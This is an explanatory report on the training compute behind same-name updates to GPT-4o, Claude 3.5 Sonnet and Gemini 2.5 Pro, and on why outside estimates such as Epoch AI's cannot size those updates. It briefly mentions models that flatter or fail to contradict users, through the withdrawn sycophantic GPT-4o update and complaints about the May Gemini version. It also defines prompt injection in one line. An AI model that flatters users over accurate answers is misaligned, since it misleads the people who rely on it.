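| Invented total, in 10^24 FLOP | Before the update | While it is live | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
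| Compute behind the served weights | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| All compute spent so far | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The first total never reaches 10^25, while the second passes it before the release. The gap depends heavily on how many candidates OpenAI discarded and how large they were, and it has published neither figure. Many of its tests may have been short runs. A regulator has to choose which total to use, and the EU has a rule on discarded experiments.

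A public record of GPT-4o after 29 April 2025 would sensibly give the restored version's compute and list the withdrawn version separately. Adding the withdrawn update's compute to the model's cumulative total would overstate the training behind the answers people were getting, but deleting it would hide work that OpenAI did and a model that it released.

The compute used to train HH, the withdrawn version, could also count towards a later one. If OpenAI built a new version from HH's weights, all of HH's training would count towards it. If OpenAI only trained the new version on people's ratings of HH's answers, the connection would be less direct. Georgetown Law listed the changes OpenAI made to the model's parameters and training data after the rollback among its open questions. By July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent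 verification.

### What OpenAI promised, and its release notes since

OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to communicate about all updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. Willison welcomed the promise of proper release notes. But the promise covered only the models' behaviour, and OpenAI did not promise to publish anything about the amount of training.

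OpenAI kept the promise in part. On 12 May 2025 it announced a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions, meant to make sure the model used the image tool when someone asked for a picture. On 7 June it announced a voice update and listed known limitations, including occasional drops in audio quality. But around the start of June it also deployed the o4-mini snapshot, which the public heard about only when OpenAI withdrew it.

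Among the later release notes, the 3 October 2025 entry comes closest to describing training. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect signs of distress more accurately, but it did not say how much training this involved. The 2026 entries for the Instant models still describe only style and quality, and list no known limitations. 9to5Mac reported a similar update to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had tuned for everyday conversation to give more direct answers with tighter formatting. None of the release notes up to August 2026 gives a compute figure for an update.

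In November 2026 OpenAI published a new kind of data about its training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's measurements of log-perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They counted 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code, and found that the score had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before.

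These scores don't reveal training compute, because a better score can come from more training or better methods. They also measure base models, so an update that only repeats the post-training, as April's probably did, wouldn't change the score. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) praised OpenAI for rare transparency and asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis.

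## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and a better model under the same name on 22 October. It presented the update as a major improvement, unlike OpenAI with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Two government institutes tested the model before release. Anthropic published 14 pages of test results and explanation, but nothing about how much further training the improvement took.

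### Same name, price, speed and cut-off

According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the upgraded model had the same price and speed as its predecessor. Only the date in its API identifier changed, from claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 to claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. Customers who requested the June snapshot still got it, and Anthropic offered the alias claude-3-5-sonnet-latest to those who wanted automatic upgrades. The identifiers Anthropic listed for Amazon's and Google's cloud services also contain the labels v1 and v2.

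In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a November 2024 interview, Anthropic's chief executive said that the company had tried the new model on a fraction of users for a day or two before the release, and that some of them remarked that Claude had become much better. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never changed a model's weights without telling anyone, and that these short tests were one of the few things that might look like an unannounced change.

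The table gives a selection of the scores in Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the document that accompanied the release.

| Test | June version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Simulated customer service, retail (TAU-bench) | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| Simulated customer service, airline (TAU-bench) | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.4% | 65.0% |
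| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Questions about charts | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Questions about documents | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Toxic requests correctly refused | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 11.0% | 5.3% |

The new version improved most on tasks that take many steps and use tools. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, although a score of 90 percent leaves little room to improve. On a harder version of the same test, the score rose from 75.1 to 78.0 percent. People who chatted with both versions preferred the new one 61 percent of the time for documents, but only 52 percent of the time for coding. The new version also refused less often, both when it should have refused and when it should not have. Sharp gains on one kind of task and changes in how often a model refuses are both typical results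 of new post-training.

Anthropic also added computer use, an experimental ability to operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the upgraded model completed 14.9 percent of tasks, compared with 7.8 percent for the next-best system and about 72 percent for people. The score rose to 22 percent without further training when Anthropic adjusted the prompt and allowed 50 steps per task instead of the standard 15. The June version could already read images, so computer use extended an existing skill.

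### What Anthropic reported and what it left out

Anthropic was inconsistent about whether the upgraded Sonnet was a new model. In the addendum it introduced "two new models", the upgraded Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in the release post it distinguished "an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet" from "a new model, Claude 3.5 Haiku".

The addendum describes safety testing in detail. Anthropic's staff tried to provoke harmful answers in fourteen policy areas and six languages, and tested for dangerous skills in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and autonomous software work. They found stronger capabilities in every domain, but none that called for stricter safeguards. METR also assessed the model independently.

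The AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain compared the upgraded model with the June version and two OpenAI models (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). When it could use software tools, the upgraded model beat all three models and human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Without tools, it did significantly worse than the experts in every area of biology tested except reading tables. The institutes tested a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might give different results. Their tests covered capabilities and safeguards, not compute. The report gives two release dates for the model, 22 October in the introduction and 10 October in the methods.

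The addendum contains no token count, chip count, training time or FLOP figure, and Anthropic did not explain how the October weights relate to the June ones. The only training it described specifically used hostile conversations to help the model resist prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. It said the stronger results in risky areas were consistent with improvements in both training and elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from better testing.

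Anthropic disclosed slightly more in June, when its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* stated that the model was below the fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) at which the company's safety policy required full tests. In October, Anthropic wrote that the new models had not triggered the full tests, but did not say why. Even if the reason was that they fell below the same threshold, the update could have been anything from a light fine-tune to a complete new pretraining run of the same size. The AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists the model's development cost and compute as "Unknown" in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*.

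### Does the same cut-off mean the same base model?

Both versions have a knowledge cut-off of April 2024, which suggests that Anthropic kept the June base model and gave it more post-training. However, at least three kinds of training would fit the unchanged cut-off, price and speed, and they differ greatly in size. The compute figures below come from the invented model in the first section, which is not based on Claude's real size.

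| Possible route to the October version | Further compute in the invented example (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| New post-training of the June base model | 4 × 10^23 |
| Continued pretraining on more material from before the cut-off, then post-training | 1 × 10^24 |
| A new base model of the same size, pretrained on data up to the same date, then post-training | 9.4 × 10^24 |

The largest figure is more than 23 times the smallest. Continued pretraining doesn't need recent data, so a developer that wants to improve a model's programming can add older code, textbooks or synthetic exercises without changing its cut-off.

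A published cut-off can also stay the same even when the training data is newer. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* later distinguished the end of the training data from the end of the period that the model knows reliably. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable period ends in January 2025. The October addendum gave a single date without specifying which kind it was.

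Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the best evidence that the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a base model. Anthropic announced Haiku on the same day as the upgraded Sonnet, and Haiku's training data cut-off was July 2024, so the company had newer data by then. If Anthropic had pretrained a new Sonnet over the summer, it would probably have used that data, though it could have started before the data was ready or reused the June model's dataset to avoid preparing another.

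Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* collected early reactions, including those of Janus, a pseudonymous user who studies the personalities of models. Janus noticed that the new version drew pictures out of text characters in nearly the same style as the June version, while the older Claude 3 Sonnet's style was much less similar. Janus concluded that the new and June versions were closely related, perhaps "different forks", though the new one had lost much of the old one's personality. The similarity fits a shared base model, but it would also fit a new base model that Anthropic post-trained on some of the same examples. Amodei said in his interview that Anthropic sometimes trains new models on people's ratings of old models' answers.

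Amodei's own comments suggest otherwise. When Lex Fridman asked him what explained the new Sonnet's leap in programming, he said the improvement was "across the board", in pretraining as well as post-training. Taken literally, this rules out an upgrade by post-training alone. But his answer began with the June version, and his example was a coding benchmark on which scores had risen from 3 percent to about 50 percent. The June version had already scored 33.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so he was describing progress over several models, and the pretraining he mentioned may have come before June.

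A later answer is more suggestive. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked why Anthropic had updated the date instead of calling the model 3.6. Amodei replied that a developer which improves its pretraining can fairly quickly make a better pretrained model with the same size and shape as the old one. He was explaining why version numbers are hard to assign, not how Anthropic made this model, but it would be an odd explanation to choose if Anthropic had done nothing of the kind.

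The cut-off and the pattern of gains still make reuse of the June base model the simplest explanation, but Amodei's answers make a retrained base a serious possibility. Anthropic certainly did some new post-training, since it described its work on prompt injection, but outsiders can't tell whether it did twenty times more than that.

### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, and which version Amodei meant

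The only public figure for the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, three months after the upgrade. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train" and that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier. He declined to give an exact number for the cost.

By then the name covered two sets of weights, and he didn't say which he meant. The date he gave fits the June version. Counting back from late January 2025 gives late January to late April 2024, which ends at about the knowledge cut-off. Any training done specifically for the October version would most likely have come after that. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months after GPT-4, which is June 2024.

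The comparisons in the same essay probably concern the October version. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was still well ahead of DeepSeek's V3 in many tests, particularly real-world coding, and in January 2025 the Sonnet that Anthropic offered as its best was the October one. If he meant that version, he compared V3 with the October version's scores but with an earlier Sonnet's cost and training date. His estimate that DeepSeek was matching US models 7 to 10 months older would then be somewhat too harsh on DeepSeek, because the October version was only about two months older than V3.

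If he meant the date to cover both versions, the expensive training behind the October model was over by about April 2024, and the two versions share a base model. If he meant only the June version, the October upgrade has no published cost. The second reading seems more likely.

The dollar figure would also be too imprecise to show an update. Amodei wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new in early 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He was describing the industry, not the October upgrade, but his figures give a sense of scale. If the original training cost $30 million, a $1 million round of reinforcement learning would add about 3 percent, and "a few $10M's" would still describe the total.

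Better methods also complicate the calculation. Amodei guessed that improvements in algorithms and hardware were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, over the four months between the two Sonnets. A developer that repeated its pretraining in October on the June budget could therefore expect a noticeably better model, and an outsider who inferred extra compute from the better scores would be wrong.

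Amodei also denied a rumour that Anthropic had used a larger or more expensive model in Sonnet's training. Willison explained that, according to the rumour, Sonnet was distilled from Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model that Anthropic had talked about but not released. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If the rumour were true, a count of the compute used to train Sonnet would leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The denial is broad ("in any way") but, like the cost, it refers to the model by name without specifying a snapshot.

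### From "3.5.1" and "3.6" to a number for every update

People who wanted to discuss the October model had to name it themselves. Mowshowitz called it Claude 3.5.1 and quoted a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that Anthropic had released a substantially different model without renaming it. Sam McAllister of Anthropic replied that the API identifiers carried dates, so nobody's software would change unexpectedly, and that adding another decimal would not improve the already awkward name 3.5. Yudkowsky accepted the point about software but asked why people should have to invent their own terms for the upgrade.

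A dated identifier protects a company that has built a product on one snapshot, but it does little to help a reader who sees "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in a news story, a table of scores or an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. To tell the versions apart, the institutes used "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (old)", and by November many users were calling the new one 3.6. Amodei agreed in the interview that Anthropic should have found a better name, but he thought software-style numbering, with 3.7 followed by 3.8, didn't suit models that can improve in one respect and change in others.

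Anthropic released its next Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and called it 3.7. Because the numbering skipped 3.6, that unofficial name for the October model stuck. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, Mowshowitz praised the new name and said he would call the October model Sonnet 3.6 from then on.

Since then Anthropic has given even small upgrades their own number. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, is a good comparison because Anthropic described it as an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the company built the model to behave much like Opus 4, and that the upgrade met neither of the conditions for new full safety tests, one of which is a fourfold rise in effective compute. Readers could therefore identify the upgrade's model family and put an upper limit on its rise in effective compute, which they could not do from the October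 2024 addendum.

The 2026 upgrades have come with more documentation. Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 under its safety policy and reported the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a full card dated 1 September. Version 5.2 followed ten weeks later and is faster and cheaper than 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, so Anthropic now sometimes uses two names for the same weights, the reverse of the 2024 problem.

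Anthropic's newer model identifiers don't include a date, so the company can no longer mark a change of weights by altering the date alone, as it did in October 2024. The version numbers make the models easier to tell apart but don't indicate how much training separates them. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the 5.2 system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between its summary of the model's training and those in earlier cards.

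## Google's experimental and preview Gemini versions

API customers could tell the two Claude 3.5 Sonnets apart because each dated identifier always pointed to the same weights. Google also put dates in the names of many trial versions of Gemini, but in May 2025 it redirected one of those dated names to a newer model.

### What the release labels promise

Google gives each Gemini version in its API one of four labels. The table summarises Google's definitions as of mid-2026.

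| Label | What customers get | Promised notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | A specific model that "usually" doesn't change, meant for finished products | None stated |
| Preview | A trial model that customers may use in finished products, sometimes with tighter usage limits | At least two weeks before Google withdraws it |
| Latest | An alias for the newest release of one kind of model, which may be stable, preview or experimental | Two weeks, by email, before the alias moves |
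| Experimental | A trial model, usually unsuitable for finished products | None, and availability can change |

These definitions cover availability and don't commit Google to publishing a model card, a list of changes or any information about training. In its documentation from early 2025, Google warned that it could swap one experimental model for another without notice, and it did not guarantee that any of them would become stable.

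In mid-2025, Google Cloud listed a retirement date for the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro that was one year after the model's release. Google was still running the model in September 2026, but only for customers who had used it before, according to Google's Gemini API changelog.

Google can shut down preview models sooner than the definition suggests. On 26 February 2026, it announced in the changelog that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on 9 March, eleven days later, though it may have emailed customers sooner. After the shutdown, the old name pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the forum thread *Gemini 3 Pro Preview vs. 3.1 Pro Preview*, a researcher studying how prompts affect reasoning said the remaining experiments would have to run on 3.1 and asked which differences between the two models might distort the results.

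### Models named only by a date

In August 2024, Google's names for experimental models included the model line, as in gemini-1.5-pro-exp-0801, but in November it left the line out. In its changelog, Google described gemini-exp-1114 as a powerful experimental model and gemini-exp-1121, released a week later, as an even more powerful one. The entries did not link either model to Gemini 1.5, the upcoming Gemini 2.0 or a size such as Pro or Flash.

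The next model, gemini-exp-1206, has no changelog entry. A developer, qvu217720, pointed out the omission in *Gemini AI Experimental 1206 has publised but they didn't update the changelog*. Someone replied that they would pass it on to the team, but the entry is still missing. *New Gemini model* (Willison, 2024) quotes the launch announcement by Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which linked the release to Gemini's first anniversary and didn't mention a model line either.

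Eleven days after the release, Google offered the model to paying users of the Gemini app. *Try our newest 2.0 Experimental Advanced model in Gemini Advanced* (Kane, 2024) placed it in the 2.0 generation but did not give its size. The Decoder guessed that it was an early look at a larger Gemini 2.0 Pro.

On 5 February 2025 Google released gemini-2.0-pro-exp-02-05. A user then reported, in *Gemini-exp-1206 is still listed under the "Available models" in the docs*, that requests for the December model were going to the February one. This supports The Decoder's guess, although a company can redirect a name to any model it considers a suitable replacement. The changelog still doesn't give a line for the two November models.

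The missing line matters for estimating compute. The releases of gemini-exp-1121 and gemini-exp-1206 were only 15 days apart. If both came from one base model, Google may have done no more than another round of post-training in between. If they came from different base models, the difference between them involves a whole pretraining run, which takes about 22 times as much compute as a round of reinforcement learning in the invented example.

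Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, according to a footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its model cards. The index has cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for 2.0 Pro.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: one dated name, three versions

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under five identifiers in twelve weeks. The table follows the changelog.

| Date in 2025 | Identifier | Google's description | What happened to the name |
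|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 | Experimental, reasons before answering by default | Shut down by 26 June |
| 4 April | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Preview for paying customers | Redirected to the May version, then to the stable one |
| 6 May | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | Better at code and at calling outside tools | Redirected to the stable version by 26 June |
| 5 June | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05 | Adjusts how much it reasons | Scheduled to shut down on 2 December |
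| 17 June | gemini-2.5-pro | Stable | Limited to past users from September 2026 |

The March and April names almost certainly referred to the same weights. In the preview's model card, Google (2025) reported scores measured on the experimental version. Google also told 9to5Google (2025) that the new labels in the Gemini app were just name changes. So the move from experimental to preview brought billing and a different label, but probably no further training.

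In May the reverse happened, and the weights changed under an existing name. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick (2025) told customers that the 03-25 version now pointed to the 05-06 one, so they would get the better model at the same price without doing anything. A customer's log in the Google developer forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* confirms the redirect. The customer requested gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, and the response's version field read gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06.

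Google used the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 as an alias, although it looked like the name of a fixed snapshot. It pointed to the March weights in April, the May weights from 6 May and the stable June weights from 26 June.

The redirect also did not apply to every model name. A user who tested the free experimental name on 7 May found that it still returned the March model (*What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?*, 2025). Google had made its weakest promise about that name, yet the weights behind it stayed the same while those behind the paid name changed. Google soon paused free access, citing high demand.

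Contributors to *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* then looked for the March model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. They fixed the random seed, set output randomness to zero, and compared the text, token counts and the probability the model assigned to each token. The March preview's results matched those of the March experimental model exactly and were completely different from the May preview's. The same identifier apparently led to different weights on two Google services at the same time.

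Anonymous users ran this test informally, but the exact match would be hard to explain if the weights differed. The method can show outsiders that a model has changed but not how much training the change took, because even a tiny fine-tune would alter the probabilities.

Google described the June preview as building on the May version and reported a 24-point gain on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. "Building on" could mean that Google continued training the May weights, or just that it improved on the earlier product. Google Cloud listed the same knowledge cut-off, January 2025, for the March, May and June versions. Further post-training is the most likely explanation for the changes, given the unchanged cut-off, the intervals of six weeks and one month between versions, and the gains aimed at coding and style, but the amount of post-training is unknown.

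### What developers objected to

Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, objected to an identifier with a date in it suddenly leading to a new model. Participants in the forum thread asked Google for a written policy on whether dated names are fixed and when it may redirect them. Kilpatrick announced the redirect on the day it happened, so it isn't quite fair that some called it silent, but customers had no time to test the new model before their software began to use it.

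Many also thought the May version was worse. They reported slower answers, more invented facts and less willingness to contradict the user, and one company's internal tests began to fail. Others found the new version followed instructions better. People who are happy with an update rarely join a complaint thread, so the thread is poor evidence of overall quality.

The thread's stronger evidence comes from a public benchmark of how well models recall long stories. Its chart showed the March experimental model scoring 90 percent with 120,000 tokens of text, while the March and May previews had lower scores that were almost the same. If the benchmark's makers tested the March preview after the redirect, as the thread's main contributor argued, they recorded the May model's score under the March model's name. Anyone using the chart to compare the two previews would have concluded that the May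 update changed almost nothing.

The change affected some developers' products as well as their measurements. Techzine reported that the developer of an app for trauma survivors asked Google to restore the settings that had let the app handle sensitive material with users' consent.

Google's case is that a preview is a trial, and that most customers want the better model without having to edit their software. That is reasonable for someone who has built little on the old version. But customers would have had less trouble if Google had shut down the March name and returned an error, because they would have known to rerun their tests. Instead, the customer who posted the log spent hours looking for a fault in the code.

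Google responded formally after eight days and promised to take the feedback on versioning into account. It has since extended the practice to stable models. On 8 October 2026 it began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash, a stable model that was eight weeks old, to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. These names contain version numbers rather than dates, but they no longer guarantee the same weights either. Customers who want to know which model answered have to save the version field from each response.

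### The late model card

Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had signed several voluntary pledges to publish such information. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three: the White House commitments of July 2023, which covered major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art; a code of conduct from the G7 countries; and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The White House pledge very probably applied, because Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

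On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the card was missing because the release was experimental. According to TIME, Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests, wanted feedback from a limited release and would publish a card at the production launch. Although Google called the release experimental, it had already opened the model to all of the Gemini app's free users, hundreds of millions of people, and on 4 April it began selling access through the paid preview.

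The card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. The tests showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

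Google also told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that fine-tuned versions would then not get their own reports, although they can behave very differently from the model they come from. Google's technical report of 17 June 2025 fits the policy, since it covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash together with two older 2.0 models. Google did revise the shorter card when it released the May preview, but its index now has a single card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, last updated on 27 June 2025, so the card, like the model, has changed under a fixed name.

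In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and acknowledges in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google's commitments were voluntary. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as when the public can first use a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable and name the outside testers.

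Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It later told TIME that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release. The institute's work therefore could not have informed the decision to launch.

The signatories' definition of deployment would have closed the gap that Google used. The definition matters beyond voluntary pledges because some legal duties also begin at release. It would not have required Google to disclose a compute figure, since the disputed passages concern capabilities, limitations and risks.

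### Hardware and earlier versions in the model cards

According to the April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Google trained the model on TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, using its software systems JAX and ML Pathways. These details aren't enough to use the hardware formula, because even the peak speed of a TPU depends on its generation.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) has a similar hardware paragraph, which explains that TPUs have a lot of fast memory and work together in large clusters. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series, based on Gemini 3 Pro, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data and hardware.

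"Based on" could mean new post-training, continued pretraining or a separate network with its own pretraining run. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* uses the phrase for a much cheaper model, which is probably a smaller network rather than Gemini 3 Pro with extra training. Google may have trained it on Gemini 3 Pro's outputs or reused its design and data.

Google was more precise in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), published for the EU, which states that Gemini 3 Pro is neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. An outsider can therefore count training compute from Gemini 3 Pro onward without adding that of Gemini 2.5. The summary repeats that the later models in the family are based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to their model cards for details, and the two 3.1 cards refer back to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

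## How far outsiders can estimate the compute behind an update

None of the developers in these cases published the token counts or chip-hours used in the standard formulas. People who want a compute figure usually turn to Epoch AI's database of AI models, the largest public record of its kind. It held 3,731 models in mid-2026, and according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), anyone can download it as a file that the group updates daily.

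### What the database records

If a developer has reported its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it estimates compute by counting operations or from the hardware used. When it has too little information for either, it can infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve matches the unknown model's score. By mid-2026 Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 1,429 models, 38 percent of its database.

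Each estimate has a confidence label. Epoch AI defines the labels as 90 percent intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten.

| Label | True value should lie within | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 | The developer reported the details, or only utilisation is a guess |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format the chips used |
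| Speculative | A factor of about 30 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. When a speculative estimate is 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI points out that developers may disclose only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, which accounts for some of this uncertainty.

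Two fields are directly relevant to updates. Epoch AI had filled in the first, the base model that a model was fine-tuned from, for 709 models. It had filled in the second, the compute used for fine-tuning, for only 260 models, or 7 percent. Many of the blanks are legitimate, since many models were never fine-tuned from another. But even if all 260 compute figures belonged to models with a recorded base model, 63 percent of the models with a recorded base model would still have no figure for fine-tuning compute.

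The documentation also gives two definitions of the main compute figure. In the field guide, it is pretraining plus fine-tuning. In the estimation notes, it covers pretraining, including any base models used as components, and fine-tuning compute goes in its own column. Anyone comparing two versions of a model has to check the notes on both entries to find out which definition Epoch AI applied.

The field guide has no rule for an update that keeps its name. Each model must have a unique name, and Epoch AI uses the best-known one. Epoch AI's benchmark data, however, usually list dated versions separately. The table gives the scores Epoch AI listed in 2026 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

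| Version | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.9 | 116.0 to 124.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 129.1 | 124.1 to 130.7 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0 to 131.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130 | Fixed reference point |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9 to 138.7 |
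| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 143.0 | 139.6 to 145.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 145.8 | 144.1 to 147.6 |

The index table has no compute column. Epoch AI could give each version its own compute figure in the main database, but for these models it would have to guess how much training separates one version from the next.

### Why subtraction fails

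Subtracting the estimated compute of the old version from that of the new one is the obvious way to size an update, but the error in either estimate can be much larger than the update. Suppose an update adds 5 percent to the invented base run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Even an estimate with Epoch AI's best label could put the base run as low as 3 × 10^24 or as high as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest estimate would be off by 40 times the size of the update.

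A short calculation shows how little information is left. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A 90 percent interval of a factor of 3 then corresponds to a standard deviation s, where

1.645 · s = log₁₀ 3, so s ≈ 0.29

The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of s√2, or about 0.41. The update raises the true value by log₁₀ 1.05, or about 0.02, which is a twentieth of that standard deviation. The updated model would get the higher estimate 52 percent of the time, so comparing the estimates would barely help identify which version had more training.

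In practice, the compute estimates for the two versions wouldn't be independent. If someone uses the same guess at the model's size for both, most of the error from that guess cancels when they subtract one estimate from the other. But the difference is then just what they assumed about the update, so the subtraction adds no information.

Even good documentation leaves uncertainty about training compute. Epoch AI calls Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, one of the best-documented models. Meta trained it for 1.72 million chip-hours, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. An estimate from its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Both estimates are sound, but they differ by 9 percent, nearly twice the size of the 5 percent update.

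Estimating the update directly is much better, but it requires the update's token count. DeepSeek published one for V3.1. It added 840 billion tokens, which is 5.7 percent of the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens given in the V3 technical report. The network kept its size, so the parameter count cancels out of this ratio, along with any error in it. The figure leaves out the new post-training, but it is still far more precise than anything an outsider could get for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

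### What the usual clues are worth

Without a token count, outsiders have to rely on the cut-off date, price, speed, benchmark scores and time since the last release.

The GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cases showed that a cut-off date reveals little about the amount of training, whether or not the date changes.

Price and speed are evidence about P in the formula 6 · P · D because they depend on how much work the network does for each token. The evidence is imperfect, since companies also change prices for commercial reasons and speed up models with better software. The compute of an update depends just as much on D, the number of training tokens, which the price does not reflect. The invented model would cost the same to run after a fine-tune on 1 billion tokens as after a completely new pretraining run on 15 trillion, although the pretraining run uses 15,000 times as much compute.

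Benchmark scores are a weak clue to the compute behind an update, because they differ between versions by about as much as their uncertainty. In the table of index scores, each version's interval overlaps the previous version's, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the two intervals only just meet. Small differences can also change direction between sources. The August snapshot of GPT-4o scores a point below the May snapshot on Epoch AI's separate page about it, but slightly above it in the index table.

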